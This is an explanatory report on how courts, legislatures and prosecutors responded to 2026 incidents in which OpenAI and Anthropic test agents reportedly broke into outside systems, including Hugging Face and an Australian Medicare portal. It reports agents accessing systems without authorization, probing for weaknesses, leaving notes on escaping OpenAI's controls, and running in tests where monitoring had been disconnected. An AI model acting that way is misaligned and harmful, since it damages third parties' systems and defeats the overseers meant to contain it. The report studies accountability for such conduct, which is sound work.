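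The states want courts to restrict OpenAI's research by barring the company from developing self-improving models unless it can show that the models are aligned with human values, according to The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*. A court would struggle to enforce such an order because researchers have no agreed test of whether a model is aligned.

### California's case

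California's suit is directly about the testing incidents. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta said in September that his office was examining OpenAI and Anthropic. He served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October. On 16 November he sued OpenAI Group PBC and the nonprofit linked to it, the OpenAI Foundation, but not Anthropic.

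According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly described far fewer cases. The total depends on what OpenAI counts as losing control and is not a count of confirmed cyberattacks. Even so, a state with a subpoena got a total within weeks, while the European Commission was still asking for a total in November.

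The state claims that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, by misleading the public about its testing and letting agents into other people's systems. It also claims that the testing is a *public nuisance*, a legal term for conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The complaint's caption does not cite SB 53, and the state's view was that the attack had not met that law's reporting threshold.

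The nuisance claim avoids the question of whether Hugging Face is a consumer, because the state can argue that unsafe testing endangers everyone who uses the internet. In 2017 a California appeals court accepted a similar theory against companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes. But lead paint was in a great many houses, and OpenAI can say that its agents seriously damaged one company. California also has to show that the harm outweighs the social value of the tests, a requirement similar to the third part of the FTC's unfairness test.

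The state wants court-ordered changes, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of up to $2,500 against each defendant for each violation. The total depends on how the judge counts violations. If each of 80 losses of control is one violation, the maximum for two defendants is:

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

For misleading statements, however, California's courts have counted each person who received the statement as a separate violation. A million recipients would raise the maximum penalty to $2.5 billion for each defendant. Judges can set a much lower amount per violation, but the main financial risk clearly comes from the deception claim.

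OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out one company for a problem that every major developer has identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. Other developers' failures are a weak defence to the claim that OpenAI misled people about its own testing, but they may help OpenAI against the nuisance claim, where a court could ask whether any developer knows how to test such models safely.

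The complaint does not establish what OpenAI's managers knew. The state makes its allegations "based on information and belief", the usual wording for claims that a plaintiff cannot yet prove, and "ignored or missed" could describe a manager who read the warnings or one who never saw them. Bonta also told the court that the full extent of the violations is unknown because OpenAI has not been open about them. If the case continues, his lawyers can demand internal messages and question the managers under oath. If OpenAI settles first, the public may get a list of new safeguards without learning who restarted the tests.

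## Inquiries by legislatures

A legislative committee can ask OpenAI who restarted the cyber tests on 7 July without alleging that anyone broke the law. The European Commission has to connect its questions to a developer's duties under the AI Act, and the FTC to deception of consumers or harm to them. A committee's questions only need to concern a subject on which its legislature might make law. A committee can also question an executive in public, whereas regulators usually keep their evidence confidential.

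Two legislatures used these powers on testing incidents in 2026. An Australian parliamentary committee questioned OpenAI about the breach of the Medicare portal, and US senator Josh Hawley demanded OpenAI's records of the Hugging Face attack. Neither is known to have learned much about the agents' behaviour or the managers' decisions that OpenAI had not already disclosed. The most revealing documents became public through the Australian parliament, though apparently not through its AI committee, and they mostly concern the government's conduct.

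### What a committee can compel

In the United States, Senate rules allow committees and subcommittees to issue subpoenas for witnesses and documents. If a company ignores a subpoena, the Senate can vote to sue it or to refer the matter to the Justice Department for prosecution. An individual convicted of contempt of Congress faces up to a year in prison. Declining to answer a senator's letter has no such legal consequences, but lying in reply can be a crime if the letter is part of an authorized committee investigation.

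Australian committees usually have the power to summon people and documents too. Under the Parliamentary Privileges Act 1987, either house can jail a person for contempt for up to six months or fine a company up to $25,000, a negligible amount for OpenAI. Distance is a bigger obstacle. A committee could summon OpenAI's staff in Australia, but the company's security team is in San Francisco, where an Australian summons has little practical force.

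The same Act broadly prevents courts from relying on what witnesses tell parliament. This makes it safer for an executive to be frank. But if Australia prosecuted OpenAI, prosecutors could not use an admission made to a committee and would have to prove the same fact with other evidence.

A committee can recommend a remedy but can't impose one, and few of its staff could interpret run records. In the Hugging Face case, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, sent three researchers to OpenAI for six days, and even they relied on AI to help with the analysis. The US Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, but a committee can still ask for help from technical staff at the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress.

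### The Australian committee

Both houses of Parliament established the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 20 August 2026, three weeks before OpenAI told the government about the Medicare breach, so Parliament did not create it to investigate the breach. *From patchwork to playbook* (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026) reports that the opposition proposed the committee and the government agreed to support it. Its terms of reference covered 13 areas, including national security, productivity, copyright, data sovereignty and the adequacy of existing laws. Submissions closed on 14 September, ten days before the public heard about the breach.

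The terms were wide enough for the committee to take up the breach anyway. AsiaOne's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe* (2026) reports that the committee called the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic to appear. Sam Altman of OpenAI declined. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that he sent Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, who flew to Sydney for the hearing on 6 October. Two Anthropic representatives appeared by video link.

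OpenAI had a commercial reason to send someone senior. Both companies had told the committee in writing that Australia would have to change its copyright law to attract data centres and AI model training. A committee with little legal power over a foreign developer can still influence laws that the developer wants changed.

Kwon began by apologizing. He repeated OpenAI's explanation that it had wanted to establish more of the facts first, but conceded that it should have told the affected organizations much sooner, even with partial information. OpenAI had also written to a mailbox for public tip-offs instead of contacting ministers. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* quotes him as explaining that staff had thought of the breach as "a technical situation" and wanted to reach their technical counterparts.

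In his most important concession, Kwon agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not sent its email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He called the attack "not super-sophisticated", which makes the failure to notice it more worrying.

Kwon also gave the committee several facts about OpenAI's response:

- OpenAI was reviewing tests of its agents back to November 2025.
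- It was monitoring models in training in real time, with an alarm if one used the internet in a way it was not supposed to.
- This monitoring had allowed it to alert the New South Wales government to another hack within 48 hours, the week before the hearing.
- A "low double-digit percentage" of its computing power now went towards making models behave as intended.

The New South Wales hack supports Kwon's claim that OpenAI had become quicker to notify victims. But if the hack was as recent as the alert, agents were still getting into other people's systems more than two months after OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own models. No published account of the hearing mentions the committee obtaining run records to check Kwon's statements.

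Anthropic's testimony shows how much a committee can miss without records. Dave Orr, the company's head of safeguards, testified that Anthropic had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no unauthorized access to Australian government systems. He said the company would tell the Australian authorities "within a matter of days, or sooner" if it found misaligned activity. Yet Anthropic had known about its model's US visa applications since late September but did not tell the State Department until two days after Orr testified.

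The visa case raises doubts about how quickly Anthropic would have notified Australia, though it doesn't make Orr's answer false, since he was talking about Australia. The members couldn't ask about the gap because they had no way of knowing about it.

The committee's broad remit also left less time for the breach. In The Point's *AI Select Committee*, Darcie Newland of the Working with Women Alliance complains that members gave AI companies "free rein to advertise" and neglected harms AI is already causing, such as its use in sexual abuse. The first complaint has some support. Near the end of Kwon's testimony, opposition member Andrew Hastie invited him to give a 60-second "elevator pitch" for the benefits of AI and of working with its makers. But the members also got Kwon to explain OpenAI's failures in public, which no regulator had done.

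The published accounts do not mention any evidence heard in private. Australian committees can hold closed sessions, and one would have suited details of how the agent got into the portal.

### The committee's recommendations

Six days after the hearing, the committee sent Prime Minister Anthony Albanese its early advice. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that the committee recommended placing independent experts inside the leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. The committee also wanted an immediate review of the protections on government data, and early access for security agencies to new models trained in Australia.

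On 10 November the government said it would introduce mandatory safety requirements for the most advanced developers, including prompt incident reports and independent evaluation, and proposed a new regulator to enforce them. According to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026), the government described these measures as aligned with the committee's early advice. The committee's influence is hard to judge because Webb and colleagues had already reported in August that the government was planning mandatory standards and legislation for early 2027.

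The government also had advice from its own rapid review of the incident. Services Australia, which runs the portal and had failed to notice the agent, helped to conduct the review. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations but did not release the findings, so the public learned what the government intended to change but not what the reviewers thought had gone wrong.

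The committee published its final report, *Artificial Intelligence – the Australian way*, in late November, and Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* covered it by the 24th. The law firm Piper Alderman counts 46 recommendations, including deadlines for incident reports, more money for the Australian AI Safety Institute and a permanent parliamentary committee on AI. The committee also wants evaluators to work inside developers with "employee-like access". Developers that train models overseas could meet this requirement through the network of national AI safety institutes, without Australia having to send its own staff to San Francisco.

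Another recommendation would bar regulators from penalizing a developer based on information it had to give certain authorities about possible unauthorized activity. This would give developers less reason to hide incidents. Regulators could still investigate independently, but they would need other ways to obtain evidence, and Australia did not yet have the AI safety regulator that the government had proposed.

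None of these recommendations changes the law by itself. Piper Alderman's summary contains no new finding about the Medicare breach. As far as the published accounts show, the committee added Kwon's explanations and concessions to the record. It also added his figures on monitoring and computing power, which nobody outside OpenAI has verified. It did not establish why the agent attacked the portal or who at OpenAI waited 29 days after the incident was on file.

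### The documents that parliament obtained

More information emerged in the Australian parliament on 23 November, when Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, tabled the government's emails and text messages about the breach at Senator Fatima Payman's request. Information Age built its timeline from these documents and does not credit the AI committee with their release.

OpenAI's email arrived at 2:42 a.m. on 10 September, but the cybersecurity team at Services Australia did not notice it until its daily mailbox check almost 36 hours later. The team confirmed the flaw on 15 September, with help from specialists who test systems by attacking them, but rated the incident "low" in impact. That evening Services Australia took the portal offline. It also told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency, which contacted OpenAI's Australian staff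 the next day.

By 18 September the minister's staff were worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready. One of them had read that OpenAI was promising to publish some incidents within six business days, and asked whether this breach was among them. Officials told the minister that the incident had no regulatory implications.

The Australian AI Safety Institute, the public body with the most obvious expertise in why models misbehave, did not hear about the incident until 19 September. That day, a ministerial staff member asked whether Services Australia had involved the institute. The agency's head of cybersecurity replied that it had not, and that his team had first focused on verifying the problem, fixing it and looking for further intrusion. The staff member then suggested advising the institute on the Monday, "as we will get asked when they were advised".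 In the first nine days, nobody appears to have asked the institute to help question OpenAI, though the cybersecurity team's priorities made sense for a damaged website.

These documents weaken the government's complaint about late notice but do not excuse OpenAI, whose delay was much longer. Parliament could get the messages because the minister answers to it, and it has no comparable power over OpenAI. The public can therefore follow the government's response almost hour by hour, but does not know what OpenAI discussed internally during the 29 days before its email.

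### Senator Hawley's inquiry

Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs the Senate's Subcommittee on Disaster Management, had a better legal position than the Australians because OpenAI is an American company. He wrote to Altman on 9 September, and Solender and Curi (2026) reported the inquiry in *Scoop* the next day. The letter contained 16 questions, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*, and gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer them and produce documents.

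Hawley asked for much of what an investigator would need. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) reports that he wanted a complete, timestamped timeline, the identity of every model involved, and an explanation of how the agents had reached the internet and why OpenAI had continued testing. He sought documents including logs, source code, internal policies, communications, incident records and OpenAI's agreements with its outside examiners. Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026) reports that he also asked for every case since OpenAI's founding in which its agents had compromised a test environment or an outside system.

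The internal communications were the most promising part of the request because they could show who approved the restart on 7 July. Hawley's letter, citing METR's assessment, already argued that OpenAI "knew that the AI agents were exhibiting rogue behavior" and let the tests continue. MeriTalk points out that METR did not determine when OpenAI became aware of the unauthorized behaviour. OpenAI's own account of the warnings it missed supports Hawley better, but neither that account nor METR's assessment shows what the managers who could have stopped the tests understood at the time.

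OpenAI's public response added no new information. Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a spokesman said the company had conducted an extensive investigation and published a detailed report. No fuller answer to Hawley has become public, and no Senate subpoena has been publicly reported. OpenAI may have supplied documents privately, but there are no reports that Hawley has published any.

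He held a hearing on 30 September, the day before his deadline. Chris Painter, METR's president, testified that agents do too much work too quickly for people to supervise in detail, so companies use AI systems to watch other AI systems. He urged the government and the developers to publish more about incidents. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that Hawley wanted developers to face the same product liability as other manufacturers, and that the hearing ended without agreement on what to do next. The article includes no testimony from OpenAI, and Painter, who could describe what METR had seen, could not answer for the managers who had let the tests continue.

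As far as press reports show, the Senate inquiry has made public no new facts about the Hugging Face attack. Members of the House of Representatives had earlier asked for internal incident logs by 24 August, and OpenAI provided some of them a week late. Mother Jones concluded from such delays that OpenAI was unlikely to comply with Senator Hawley's request. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but OpenAI's partial answer to the House supports the magazine's doubts.

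Representative Greg Casar, one of the House critics, objected that giving "hand-picked investigators six days of supervised access" was no substitute for releasing the evidence to the public. Casar is a Democrat and Republicans controlled the House, so he could write letters but could not issue subpoenas himself.

A subpoena can be considerably more effective than a request. California's attorney general served one on OpenAI that autumn, and by mid-November he could cite OpenAI's count of more than 80 losses of control. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into the company's cybersecurity incidents. Hawley had asked for a similar list in September, but the public has seen nothing from it.

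Hawley may have lacked the votes or support to go further. Krishnan notes that Hawley's views on liability put him at odds with much of his party and the White House, which prefer voluntary commitments. He will also soon lose the chairmanship. Democrats won both houses in the midterm elections and will take over the committees and their subpoena power on 3 January 2027, according to Hendrix and Jackson (2026) in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*. The subcommittee's next chair could send OpenAI the same 16 questions under subpoena or let the inquiry lapse.

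## Lawsuits and criminal law

A private plaintiff can also force OpenAI to produce internal messages, without the support of a committee chair or a regulator. In the *discovery* stage of an American civil case, each side must give the other relevant documents and answer questions under oath. But the plaintiff must have suffered a legal injury itself. Hugging Face, whose injury is the clearest, had not sued by early October 2026. A nonprofit that the agents did not attack filed the main private suit over the breach.

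### Discovery as an investigation

The plaintiff's lawyers can demand run records and emails, send written questions, and take managers' testimony under oath. They can also subpoena outsiders such as METR and CrowdStrike. If a company destroys evidence, the judge can fine the company or treat a disputed fact as proved.

A plaintiff might also be able to examine the model through discovery. Federal and California rules let a party ask to test or sample the other side's electronic information, not just read it. According to MeriTalk, Senator Hawley complained that the outside examiners could not query the internal model involved in 95% of the attack activity. A plaintiff's expert could ask a judge for that access. OpenAI would object that it endangered security and trade secrets, but courts have ordered large disclosures from the company before. In November 2025, a magistrate judge in the copyright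 litigation brought by the New York Times and others ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million anonymized ChatGPT conversations.

The public may see little of the evidence that a lawsuit uncovers. Companies usually get a protective order that keeps confidential documents between the parties and their experts. In California, a judge needs a strong reason to seal evidence that a party relies on at trial, but that rule does not cover documents that stay in the lawyers' files. Most civil cases settle before trial, and a settlement can require the plaintiff to return or destroy the documents it received.

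Even a trial may not produce an account of events. A jury in a negligence case typically answers a short list of questions and sets the damages. In California, a judge who decides a case without a jury must explain the factual and legal basis of the decision if a party asks. A judge would decide the nonprofit's suit this way, so it is more promising as an investigation than its modest claim of injury suggests.

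### The suits over the incidents

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the complaint at length. LASST alleges that OpenAI broke section 502 of California's Penal Code, the state's computer-crime law, by knowingly accessing Hugging Face's systems without permission or causing such access. It also alleges that OpenAI took data and introduced a "computer contaminant".

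Section 502 lets the owner of a hacked computer sue, but LASST owns none of the computers involved, so it is suing under the Unfair Competition Law, treating the violation of section 502 as an unlawful business practice. A private plaintiff under that law must have lost money or property. LASST says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators and the public on the breach. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar injury in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), where a doctors' association had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy. The time must serve the organization's existing mission and must not be spent preparing for the lawsuit. OpenAI will presumably question whether briefing people about AI incidents diverted staff from LASST's ordinary work or was part of it.

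LASST is asking for an injunction rather than damages, which the Unfair Competition Law does not provide. The injunction would forbid OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorization, directly or through its agents. Lotz (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* that LASST also calls it unfair for OpenAI to push the costs of its testing onto others, and points to an open letter in which OpenAI and other companies urged organizations to strengthen their cyber defences.

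To show that OpenAI acted knowingly, LASST alleges that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* (Atkins, 2026) describes the same claim, that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control. Discovery would focus on what the managers knew before the restart on 7 July. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit", and the press has reported no ruling.

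Tyler Whitmer, LASST's founder, said LASST went ahead because Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, was doing nothing, for what he called structural reasons. In July Hugging Face had asked OpenAI for $100 million and the release of the agents' full run records. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* noted that nothing forced OpenAI to provide either. Nvidia, which sells chips to OpenAI, has since bought Hugging Face and has little reason to spend years in court with such a large customer.

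A second private suit mainly concerns future risks. *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development* (Atkins, 2026) reports that nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI in a California state court on 12 November to freeze the development of advanced AI that could escape human control. The court could decide that case largely on the companies' own predictions of catastrophe, without examining what happened on a particular night in July. The California attorney general's suit, filed four days later, concerns the testing incidents much more directly.

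In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, shareholders with a proper purpose can inspect certain company records before suing. A 2025 amendment to state law largely limits this to formal documents such as board minutes, which would show whether the directors had heard about the escapes in May and June, but probably not what an engineer wrote to a colleague. Shareholders can also sue directors who made no good-faith effort to monitor a central risk. If a listed company misled investors about its testing, shareholders can sue for securities fraud, but federal law generally halts discovery until the case survives a motion to dismiss.

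### What a negligence claim would have to prove

Hugging Face could sue OpenAI for negligence, for which it would have to prove duty, breach, causation and damage. It could use the many statements OpenAI has published about the attack as evidence against the company, but those statements cover some of the four elements much better than others.

**Duty** is a question of law, so OpenAI's admissions do little to settle it. Californians generally owe reasonable care to anyone they might foreseeably harm, but negligence law usually does not compensate purely financial losses. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the state's Supreme Court applied that rule to local businesses that lost income because of a gas leak but suffered no injury or property damage. OpenAI could argue that Hugging Face's staff time and replacement credentials are the same kind of loss. Hugging Face would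 answer that the agents interfered with its servers, and much would depend on whether the court treated that interference as property damage.

**Breach** means failing to take reasonable care. OpenAI has published the warnings it missed, but what it concedes about them is based on hindsight. A court judges care by what a reasonable developer would have done at the time.

Evidence from outside OpenAI's report may therefore matter more. In *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, the blogger seldo points to a paper on ExploitGym, the hacking test whose data the agents were seeking. Sixteen authors, some from OpenAI, published the paper on 11 May. In the test, GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, the hidden pieces of data that prove a successful break-in, but 90 did not count because the model got in through a weakness other than the assigned one. So OpenAI researchers had helped document that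 such models look for other ways in, though this happened inside the test and did not show that a model would attack a company.

Two days later, on 13 May, OpenAI's agents took over two Hugging Face accounts and sent oddly formatted files to the company's servers. The Straits Times' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, discovered this months afterwards. He and others who reviewed the evidence thought the agents were looking for a way in, but they found no sign that this led to a breach. Anonymous sources in The Straits Times' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* also describe agents leaving notes on how to escape OpenAI's controls, and earlier tests in which monitoring systems had been disconnected. OpenAI said that report contained several inaccuracies but did not identify them, and sworn testimony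 could settle the dispute.

OpenAI's repairs since July would help a plaintiff less. American courts generally do not allow later safety improvements as proof of earlier negligence, so that companies are not punished for making repairs. OpenAI can point out that other developers had similar failures, but courts have long held that a whole industry can be careless.

OpenAI's admission is strongest on causation. The company accepts that its models carried out the attack, and section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant from arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously. The plaintiff still has to show that a particular careless decision led to the harm. If OpenAI had stopped the tests on 5 July and not restarted them, the July break-in would presumably not have happened. It is less clear that noticing the May probing would have prevented it, since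 OpenAI might have fixed one flaw and continued testing.

Proving **damage** requires figures that only the victim has. Hugging Face can prove much of the intrusion without discovery. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the company's report, which says it reconstructed the attack from logs in a code sandbox the agent had used and deciphered most of the encrypted material with an openly available AI model. But a record of the agent's actions doesn't show how much the attack cost the company. The known damage in the Medicare case is so slight that a negligence claim would probably fail at this step, and a near miss that harmed nobody gives rise to no claim.

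### When an outside firm ran the test

Irregular built the tests involved in Anthropic's three intrusions, so a victim could sue both companies. Their contract may specify which company ultimately pays, but it doesn't bind the victim.

A company that hires a contractor is often not liable for the contractor's mistakes. It is more likely to be liable when the work carries a special danger that it should have recognized, and letting a capable model attack computers without its usual safeguards may well be work of that kind. Anthropic would also be responsible for its own conduct, including monitoring that largely missed these tests.

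Suppose a victim lost $2 million and a Californian jury put 60% of the fault on Anthropic, 30% on Irregular and 10% on the victim's own security (all invented figures). The victim could recover:

(0.6 + 0.3) × $2 million = $1.8 million

Under California's rules for financial losses, the plaintiff could collect the whole sum from Anthropic, which could then seek Irregular's $600,000 share from Irregular. The ban on blaming an autonomous AI still allows arguments about how to divide fault among people and companies.

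Anthropic has said publicly that it is willing to approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible. That admission is evidence against Anthropic, but it does not establish whether Irregular was also at fault or how responsibility should be divided between them. The messages in which the two firms agreed on the test set-up would be better evidence. A lawsuit is a good way to get them, since each firm would have a financial reason to show what the other had been told.

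### What computer-crime law requires

Techdirt reports that people online are asking why nobody has charged OpenAI and Anthropic under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American law against hacking. The difficulty for a prosecutor is proving a guilty state of mind. The CFAA, the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 and the Californian law in LASST's suit all specify what the defendant must have intended or known.

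| Offence | Mental state about the access | Mental state about the damage |
|---|---|---|
| CFAA: obtaining information | Intent to access without authorization | None required |
| CFAA: reckless damage | Intent to access without authorization | Recklessness |
| CFAA: sending damaging code or commands | Knowledge of sending them | Intent |
| California Penal Code 502: unauthorized access | Knowledge | None required |
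| UK Act, section 1: unauthorized access | Intent to gain access, and knowledge that it is unauthorized | None required |
| UK Act, section 3: impairing a computer | Knowledge that the act is unauthorized | Intent or recklessness |

Recklessness by the company is therefore not enough on its own. Both countries punish reckless *damage*, but only by someone who intended the unauthorized access or knew that the act was unauthorized. A manager who restarted the tests knowing that the agents might escape again risked unauthorized access, but neither Act makes taking that risk a crime. A British prosecutor would also need a significant link to the UK, such as the target computer being there.

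Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a self-copying program in 1988 that spread much faster than he had planned and crashed computers across the United States. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991, holding that prosecutors had to prove he intended the unauthorized access but did not have to prove he intended the damage. Morris wrote his program to enter other people's computers, while OpenAI's engineers, as far as anyone knows, wanted their agents to stay inside the test.

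LASST tries to get around this by alleging willful blindness. American courts can treat a person as knowing a fact if the person believed it was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. OpenAI's repairs before the restart suggest that somebody was trying to keep the agents in, so the failure looks more like carelessness than willful blindness. It would look more like willful blindness if someone had warned in a message that the agents would get out again, and an instruction not to look into it had followed.

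Hugging Face could also sue under the CFAA, which allows civil claims for losses of at least $5,000 within a year, including the cost of responding to an attack. It would have to prove the same intent. The Act also excludes civil claims for negligent software design, and OpenAI would certainly cite that exclusion.

### Whose mind counts when an agent acts

The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) writes that a person would have committed a crime if they had knowingly used an unknown flaw to enter another organization's systems, but it considers the question more complex when an agent does so. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) likewise ask in *AI Gone Rogue* whether a company could face liability under the CFAA for what an autonomous agent does.

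American courts usually find a company guilty because an employee committed the offence at work and at least partly for the company's benefit. English courts have traditionally looked for a guilty mind among the people who direct the company, though Parliament has extended this to senior managers for some offences. An AI agent is neither an employee nor a director. Prosecutors can charge a person who willfully causes someone or something else to do a criminal act, but they still have to prove that person's own state of mind.

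*Amazon v. Perplexity*, a recent American decision about an AI agent that helps people use websites, shows why attributing the *act* is easier. According to Ropes & Gray (2026), the court held on those facts that the user, not the AI tool, accesses the site. They add that it may matter whether the user's device or the AI itself communicates with the site. OpenAI was the developer, the user and the operator of the computers in its own test, so on either approach the access would probably be OpenAI's. But Perplexity's customers wanted the agent to visit Amazon, while nobody at OpenAI is known to have wanted a visit to Hugging Face.

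Some scholars would also attribute the software's state of mind to the company. In *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020), the law professor Mihailis Diamantis argues that the law must sometimes treat a company as intending what its automated systems decide, because companies could otherwise escape liability by replacing employees with software. LASST's complaint quotes a finding that could support this theory: METR reported that some agents described their conduct in their reasoning as "out of scope and unethical".

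Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) that, because AI programs have no intentions, the law should hold the people and companies behind them to objective standards of behaviour, such as reasonable care. That favours negligence suits and regulation over hacking charges. Sacharoff's reading of the CFAA in *Criminal Trespass and Computer Crime* would also make a prosecutor's job harder, though he did not write about AI agents. He argues that courts trying to narrow the Act have focused on the words "without authorization" when they should focus on the defendant's mental state.

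Diamantis is right about the incentive, but his approach would work badly with the evidence from these incidents because it would make a company's guilt depend on what its model wrote while reasoning. A court might excuse Anthropic because its models wrote as if their targets were simulated, although the company has since backed away from treating such writing as strong evidence of belief. Under Ayres and Balkin's approach, a court would look at what the developer did, which emails and testimony can show. On the public evidence, a hacking charge against OpenAI would be weak, and one against Anthropic would be weaker still because its staff thought the models had no internet connection.

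### Police and prosecutors

No prosecutor is publicly known to have charged a developer or opened a criminal case over the 2026 incidents. The FBI learned of the Hugging Face attack in July, according to The Straits Times, but declined to comment. This doesn't rule out an inquiry, because American investigators often work for months without confirming one.

Australia came closest to a public criminal inquiry. ITPro reports that Australia's taskforce was to consider whether to refer the Medicare intrusion to police. By 10 November the government was focusing on future cases instead. Head Topics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack* reports that OpenAI was not expected to face consequences for the intrusion, which the prime minister described as minor.

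The government is instead working with the federal police to study new offences, including one for companies that fail to prevent wrongdoing. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* says only that the government is considering criminal-law reform for serious misconduct. Britain already has a failure-to-prevent offence for bribery. A company is guilty if someone acting for it pays a bribe, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent this. Prosecutors do not need to prove that its directors knew.

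Such a law would focus a criminal case on safeguards, which most of the evidence concerns. But the bribery offence requires that a person committed bribery. If an AI agent is not legally capable of committing the crime of hacking, Parliament would have to define the trigger by what the agent did, regardless of anyone's intent.

### When an internal report stays secret

OpenAI's separate internal review of how it handled the incidents is the document most likely to show who approved the restart. OpenAI could try to keep that review out of a lawsuit by claiming *attorney–client privilege*, which protects confidential communications made to get legal advice, or *work-product protection*, which covers material prepared because of expected litigation. Neither protects the underlying facts, so the run records and the messages sent in July would remain open to discovery even if a lawyer later collected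 them.

In 2019, a hacker took data on about 100 million people from the bank Capital One. The bank already had an agreement with the security company Mandiant to respond to incidents. After the breach, the bank's outside law firm signed a new agreement under which Mandiant would do essentially the same work but report to the lawyers. Customers who sued the bank asked for Mandiant's report.

A federal magistrate judge in Virginia ordered Capital One to hand over Mandiant's report in May 2020, and a district judge upheld the order the next month. The court asked whether Mandiant would have written a substantially similar report if nobody had expected a lawsuit, and concluded that the bank would have needed one anyway. The bank had first paid for the work from a business budget and had shared the report with about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountants.

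Later courts mostly followed this reasoning. In 2021 a federal judge in Washington ordered Clark Hill, a law firm that had been hacked, to produce an outside firm's report, partly because Clark Hill had shared the report with its IT staff and the FBI. Another federal court reached a similar result that year in a case about the convenience-store chain Rutter's. In 2015 a court had protected most of the material prepared for the retailer Target's lawyers, because Target ran two investigations, an ordinary one into the breach and a separate one to inform its lawyers.

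CrowdStrike's work for OpenAI had both legal and technical purposes. A court applying the *Capital One* test would probably protect analysis written only for the lawyers, but not a technical account OpenAI needed to repair its systems. The federal rulings do not bind the California state court hearing LASST's suit. California courts look at the dominant purpose of the relationship or communication, and they give a lawyer's own written impressions nearly absolute protection. If OpenAI's lawyers led the internal review to prepare for lawsuits, the company would have a serious argument for withholding it.

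These rulings can also damage the investigation. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed lawyers, insurers and forensic specialists for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), and found that lawyers often tell investigators not to write a full report or record their recommendations. A developer that voluntarily gives a privileged document to a regulator may also have to give it to private plaintiffs, because most American appeals courts hold that such disclosure waives the privilege. Some accident-investigation boards avoid this problem because the law keeps their reports out of damages suits.

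## Outside investigators invited by the developer

A developer can show outsiders its run records within days, without a subpoena or lawsuit. OpenAI signed an agreement to do so on 29 July 2026, nine days after it realized that its models had attacked Hugging Face. Four weeks later, three outside researchers published a 91-page account of what the agents had done, the fullest outside investigation of a testing incident so far. But OpenAI decided which questions the researchers would answer and which records they would see, and it could remove parts of their account.

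### The terms OpenAI set

Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported on 24 July that OpenAI had promised a thorough review with external advisors, overseen by its board's Safety and Security Committee, and a public technical report at the end. Four days later, METR proposed that developers log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The investigators would ask what "motives" had driven the misbehaviour and how training had produced them. Ideally, independent researchers would carry out the investigations, or at least review them.

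OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine the attack. The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, who worked under contract to METR. The two organizations' joint report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes the terms of the investigation unusually openly.

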